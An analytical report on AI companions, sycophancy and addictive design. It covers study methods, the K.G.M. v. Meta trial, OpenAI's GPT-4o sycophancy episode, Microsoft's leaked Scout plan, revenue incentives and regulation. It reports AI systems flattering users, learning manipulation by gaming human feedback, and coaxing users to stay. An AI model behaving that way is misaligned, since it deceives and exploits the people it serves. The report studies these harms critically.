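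Confiding in other people usually goes with feeling better. The researchers in Stanford University (2026) suggest that chatbots can't confide in return and may respond badly to emotional messages. Zhang calls AI companionship a "social snack". But someone in distress may also have more to confide, and the survey measured people only once, so it cannot show that anyone's loneliness got worse. The title of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) therefore goes further than the data.

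Comparing loneliness among users and non-users of AI companions can be very misleading. Suppose 200 people in a town of 1,000 are lonely. Sixty of them use a companion, as do 80 of the other 800. Before the companion has had any effect, 43 per cent of users are lonely, compared with 16 per cent of non-users. If it then relieves the loneliness of ten users, 36 per cent of users are still lonely, so a survey would find much more loneliness among users than non-users even though the companion had helped.

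Longer studies can show whether loneliness or companion use came first. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes research led by Aalto University that covered two years. The research suggests that companions can comfort people at first but later draw them away from important relationships. Even in a study that long, people who start using a companion may already be withdrawing from friends. Researchers also have no agreed definition or scale for dependence on AI, so it is hard to tell whether a heavy user has an addiction, an attachment or a hobby.

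### How to detect a changed preference

To find out whether an assistant changes what people want, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different models and measure the same people's preferences before and after the change of model. A developer could do this when it replaces a model by letting a random group of users keep the old one for three months.

Before and after the change, both groups would compare pairs of equally accurate answers to the same questions, one plain and one flattering. Everyone would then use the same model for a month before a final comparison. If the new model's users were happier only while they had it, it probably served them better or was better at winning ratings. If they still chose flattering answers more often at the end, their preferences had changed. If they only used the assistant more, they had probably formed a habit.

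If each person chose between one pair of answers, the developer would need about 10,000 people in each group to reliably detect a rise from 50 to 52 per cent in the share choosing the flattering answer. It should also ask people whether they welcome the change. Many assistants keep notes on their users, so both groups would need to keep those notes when they switched assistants. Otherwise, people might return to an assistant just because it had notes on them.

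The same test would also measure the strength of the incentive to influence users. The earlier example of retraining on regular users' ratings assumed that a month of flattery raises approval of flattering answers by 20 percentage points, but nobody has measured the real figure. If it is one point, such retraining gives a chatbot very little reward for changing its users' preferences.

Developers can already try a new model on a small group of users, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update. Anthropic's researchers examined each conversation separately, so they could not follow a person from one month to the next. In an Anthropic pilot, three outside research institutions designed their own studies of Claude's usage data. But only the developer can randomly assign users to different models.

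## Company and court records: what developers chose

Internal memos, test results and testimony sometimes show whether a developer knew how its product affected people and had another choice. They can show what the company had measured when it made a decision, and which warnings its staff had given. Experiments and usage data can show the effect itself, but they seldom show whether the developer knew about it or had an alternative.

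These records are also a biased sample. Lawyers search a company's files for the most damaging sentences, and reporters have little reason to write about a leaked memo on faster search results. If one memo in a thousand proposed hooking users, a company with 100,000 memos would have 100 of them, enough evidence for a trial, even if all the others were about improving the product. Companies also choose what to include when they publish accounts of their own mistakes.

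### K.G.M. v. Meta

In K.G.M. v. Meta, a 20-year-old Californian, whom her lawyers called Kaley, argued that Instagram and YouTube had harmed her as a child because their makers had designed them to be addictive. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction trial* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that she began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, but Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) gives her starting age for Instagram as 11. She testified that she used to run to the school bathroom to count her likes, and that she developed depression and a distorted image of her body.

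Her lawyers attacked endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters. They focused on design because Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects companies from liability for what their users post, and the jurors had to disregard the content she saw. In practice, design and content are hard to separate. Nobody would scroll through an endless feed of dull posts for long, and in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the content makes people keep watching on impulse.

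The jury saw internal documents about Meta's efforts to attract and keep young users. According to one, the company had to attract children as "tweens", before they turned 13, to "win big with teens". According to another, 11-year-olds returned to Instagram at four times the rate they returned to rival apps, although Instagram's minimum age is 13.

The first document describes a strategy much like selling cigarettes cheaply to beginners, so at least some people at Meta were thinking long term. Neither document shows why the children came back. They may have liked Instagram better than other apps, formed a habit, or followed their friends.

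Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, answered questions about these documents by asking why people would keep using a product if they weren't having a good experience. The field experiments suggest that weak self-control and a reluctance to quit alone are two reasons.

Meta blamed Kaley's difficult home life and pointed out that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube argued that it is more like television than social media. According to its data, she spent an average of about one minute a day on YouTube Shorts, its endlessly scrolling feed of short videos. That figure is a good answer to the complaint about scrolling, but Shorts launched only in 2020, when she was about 14, so it is little help in judging her earlier years on YouTube.

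On 25 March 2026, the jury found both companies negligent. Nine of the 12 jurors had to agree on each claim, and two consistently dissented. The majority decided that the companies knew their design was dangerous for minors, or likely to be, and had failed to warn users adequately. They awarded Kaley $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. Meta's share of the total was 70 per cent, or $4.2 million.

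That is a trivial sum for Meta, but the trial was a test case for about 2,000 others. If each ended with the same award, the total would be $12 billion.

The jury had to decide only whether the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, a lower standard than being its main cause. It didn't have to decide whether the apps had changed what she wanted or exploited a weakness that most children have. No one had to show that improving the apps would have earned Meta less than making them harder to put down.

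In June, the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to set the verdict aside, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July. YouTube followed on 13 July. The companies' lawyers objected throughout the trial to evidence about content, so the appeal may well depend on whether a court can separate a feed's design from the posts in it.

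A second test case in Los Angeles ended in settlements before a verdict. Meta settled with the two plaintiffs in October, according to CBS News' *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial* (2026). The other defendant, Snap, settled on 2 November during jury selection, as Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports.

### The GPT-4o update

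OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a developer choosing between users' approval and its own staff's doubts. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added user ratings to these signals, and OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

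Before the launch, the model did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the launch process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response and later called the decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI finished the launch on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began returning all users to an earlier version, which took about a day.

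*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By April 2025, the share of people who returned to ChatGPT every day or week had become an important measure of success at the company. OpenAI narrowed many candidates for the update to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, then tested those on users. Users preferred the answers from a candidate called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

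The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user, and set up a chat channel to discuss the problem. So the company had evidence before it decided that users liked HH and that HH flattered them. The alternative was to wait and give up, for a time, the extra return visits suggested by the tests, since the company does not seem to have had an equally popular honest model to choose instead.

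HH flattered users so obviously that it failed within days. When a user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot said the idea had potential, and many users complained. GG, the version OpenAI went back to, flattered users less obviously and lasted longer. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, more or less acknowledged at the time that GG was sycophantic too. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions.

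This suggests that users punish flattery when they notice it, which limits what a developer can gain from it. It also means that complaints are a poor way to detect milder flattery. GG remained the default until OpenAI released the less flattering GPT-5 in August.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and to treat sycophancy and similar faults as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates earlier. These changes give the company more reason to avoid flattery, because flattery may now delay a model's launch.

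Another of its plans may be less helpful. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI blames too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would correct answers that please people at first but annoy them later. But as Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob shows, a longer horizon can also reward a system for changing people so that they are more satisfied later. For instance, users who have come to depend on daily praise may be very satisfied with a model that provides it.

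Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His goals for them included increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose among several chatbot personalities.

A company can meet such a target by giving better answers, and OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company watches whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Zuckerberg made almost the same argument in court, and OpenAI's version has the same weakness. More people had also come back in the tests of HH.

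### A plan to "make people addicted"

Microsoft seemed to make addiction an explicit aim in a leaked plan for its AI assistant Scout. 404 Media's *Microsoft Wants to 'Make People Addicted' to its New AI Assistant* revealed the plan in June 2026, on the day Scout launched. The first of its three phases was "Make people addicted", and more functions would come later. Scout can act for its user in Microsoft's office programs, for example by sending emails or changing a calendar. Microsoft had been testing it on employees since March under the name ClawPilot.

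404 Media published more of the plan's wording in a second article, *Satya Nadella ‘Not Sure’ Who Said Microsoft Wanted to Make Addictive AI*. In the first phase, the team would attract more users and build skills and tools that make people "depend on it daily". According to the plan, this was already happening. The plan listed two executives as its authors, Omar Shahine, who leads Scout, and Jakob Werner. According to a note, they wrote it with an AI and a human "verified every sentence".

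Two days after the first article, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told staff that addiction was "absolutely a non goal" and that the company was doing the opposite. He wrote that he didn't know what the document was, and that whoever was writing and leaking it might want to work elsewhere. A spokesperson said Microsoft wanted to give people more time, not more screen time.

App developers often call a product addictive when they only mean that people like it. The plan's method, adding tools that people come to rely on, could be an ordinary way of serving them. It could also keep them by making it hard to leave, since someone whose assistant handles all her email would have to set everything up again elsewhere. The plan puts daily dependence ahead of new functions, but it doesn't show what Microsoft went on to build or whether anyone compared the costs of the two approaches.

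Nadella's message also shows why such evidence may become rarer. When a memo can lead to a scandal or a lawsuit, employees have good reason to write more carefully, whether or not they change the product. A company may even avoid testing whether its product is habit-forming, because a lawyer could later use the results against it.

In *Should AI Be Addictive?* (2026), the technology writer John Battelle finds it odd that the scandal hit Microsoft, which has the smallest advertising business of the big technology companies and has had little success making addictive products for consumers. He traces the problem to advertising, which gives a company a reason to want people's time.

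### What different kinds of income reward

AI developers earn money from subscriptions, usage fees and, increasingly, advertisements. In the theory of addictive platforms, a company that charges a fixed price earns nothing more when users stay longer. AI developers also have a reason to keep conversations short, because they pay for computing every time the model answers.

| Income | Effect of one more conversation on profit | What the developer gains from a habit |
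|---|---|---|
| Fixed subscription | A loss equal to the computing cost | More renewals |
| Payment per use | A gain equal to the margin on each use | More paid uses |
| Advertisements | A gain if they earn more than the computing cost | More advertisements seen |

Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and has 100 conversations that each cost the developer 5 cents, leaving it $15. If 90 per cent of subscribers renew each month, the average one stays for ten months, and the developer keeps $150. If a more absorbing version doubled use, the developer would keep only $10 a month. To earn more than before, it would need the average subscriber to stay for more than 15 months, which requires a renewal rate above 93.3 per cent.

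Under a subscription, the extra time users spend with a chatbot costs the developer money, but a fairly small rise in renewals can outweigh that cost. The developer would do best if people kept subscribing but didn't use the chatbot very much. A more useful chatbot would increase renewals, and so might one that made people attached to it.

Charging per use directly rewards developers for longer work, because they earn more when a model takes ten steps than when it takes two. The main check on this is the customer's bill, since software companies that pay per use can compare models by the cost of finishing a task, which makes padding risky. Someone who pays per message for an AI companion has no finished task by which to judge the price.

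A developer loses money on every conversation with a free user until it shows advertisements. If a conversation costs 5 cents in computing and its advertisements earn 6, the developer gains 1 cent instead of losing 5, so it has a reason to want more conversations.

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would show advertisements in ChatGPT to adults in the United States on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. Under its rules, advertisements are labelled, appear separately from the answers and don't influence what the chatbot recommends. OpenAI promised not to sell users' data or show their conversations to advertisers, and to keep advertisements away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. It also said it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

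OpenAI's rule protecting the answers matters most. In Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's experiment with e-books, a chatbot sold far more sponsored books by arguing for them than by listing them first. Under the rule, OpenAI gives up that kind of argument, at least openly. But if training rewarded the model for clicks on the advertisements below its answers, it could learn to write answers that make people want the products, without being told to.

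The promise about time still allows a developer to aim for more daily users, as OpenAI did in October 2025, and each return visit is another chance to show an advertisement. Battelle writes that OpenAI is modelling its advertising platform largely on Instagram's. The company also sets its own rules, so it can change them if they become expensive.

### How law changes the price

A fine raises the expected cost of influencing people. Suppose a platform with $100 billion in annual revenue earns an extra $100 million a year from a feature that keeps people watching against their better judgement. If the largest possible fine is 6 per cent of revenue, or $6 billion, the feature becomes unprofitable once the yearly chance of that fine exceeds about 1.7 per cent. Whether a regulator can prove its case therefore matters more than the size of the fine.

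A rule can also cut what the company gains. The settlement that Meta reached with American states on 26 August 2026, a week into a federal trial in Oakland, does some of each. Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta Platforms* (2026) lists the main terms for children on Instagram and Facebook:

- A limit of two hours a day across both apps, for five years.
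- Compulsory pauses after 15 minutes of continuous use, and again at 60 and 90 minutes.
- No access between midnight and 6 a.m., and no push notifications during school hours.
- Limits on beauty filters and visible counts of likes.

According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026), only a parent can lift the daily limit, and young users will also be able to choose a feed that isn't personalised. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the settlement needs court approval.

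According to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026), Meta will pay up to $18 billion over ten years, including a separate agreement with Texas. That averages up to $1.8 billion a year, or about 1 per cent of the more than $160 billion Meta took in during 2024. The payments don't depend on how absorbing Meta makes its apps from now on, so the settlement's limits probably do more to change its incentives.

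A cap can help even people who would have stayed within it, as in Ichihashi and Kim's model. A two-hour limit may do little for a child who spends one hour a day on Instagram. But if Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube accept similar terms, the limit falls to 60 minutes on each platform and lasts ten years.

Meta (2026) has publicly called on TikTok and YouTube to join, since teenagers move between dozens of apps. The company has a commercial reason to ask, because a limit on Meta alone sends some of the children's time to its rivals. A limit on all of them would prevent this.

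The pauses could also serve as the test for impulsive use that Kleinberg and colleagues suggest. If a large share of children left at the 15-minute pause and didn't return, many of them had probably been scrolling on impulse. The settlement provides for an independent auditor, who could check this if Meta shared the data.

Three other laws apply more generally, two of them European and one Californian.

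| Law | When it applies | Status | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU fails to assess or reduce serious risks, including risks to mental wellbeing | Preliminary finding against TikTok's design in February 2026 | Up to 6% of worldwide revenue |
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | An AI system distorts someone's behaviour by manipulative or deceptive means, with significant harm done or likely | In force since February 2025 | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
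| California's companion chatbot law | A chatbot can meet social needs and keep up a relationship over time | In force since January 2026 | $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is higher |

The Digital Services Act has already changed one company's choice. In 2024, TikTok Lite users in France and Spain could earn points toward rewards by watching videos. The European Commission opened proceedings in April, and by August TikTok had made a binding promise to withdraw the scheme from the EU.

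In February 2026, the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's main app also breaks the law, because of its endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It suggested real breaks in screen time and changes to the recommendations. TikTok can reply before any decision on a fine. The Commission can act if TikTok didn't properly assess or reduce the risks. It doesn't have to prove that the app made a particular person ill, as Kaley's lawyers had to do for Instagram.

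The AI Act covers chatbots more directly, but its test for manipulation is much harder to meet. The manipulation must noticeably weaken a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

A regulator can rely on a system's manipulative effect without proving that the company intended it. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 consider systems that learn manipulation by gaming human feedback, as Williams and colleagues' small chatbot did. Advice like the chatbot's to the pharmacist, on how to sell stolen medicines unnoticed, could plausibly meet the standard. Flattery that makes someone a little less willing to apologise almost certainly wouldn't, even if it affected millions of people.

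California's law, Senate Bill 243, deals mainly with disclosure and suicide. A companion chatbot's operator must tell users they are talking to an AI if they could reasonably think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to users who talk about killing themselves. If the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.

An earlier draft of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving out rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more, but legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed. The law therefore adds no cost for a developer whose companion chatbot answers a goodbye by hinting at "one more thing".
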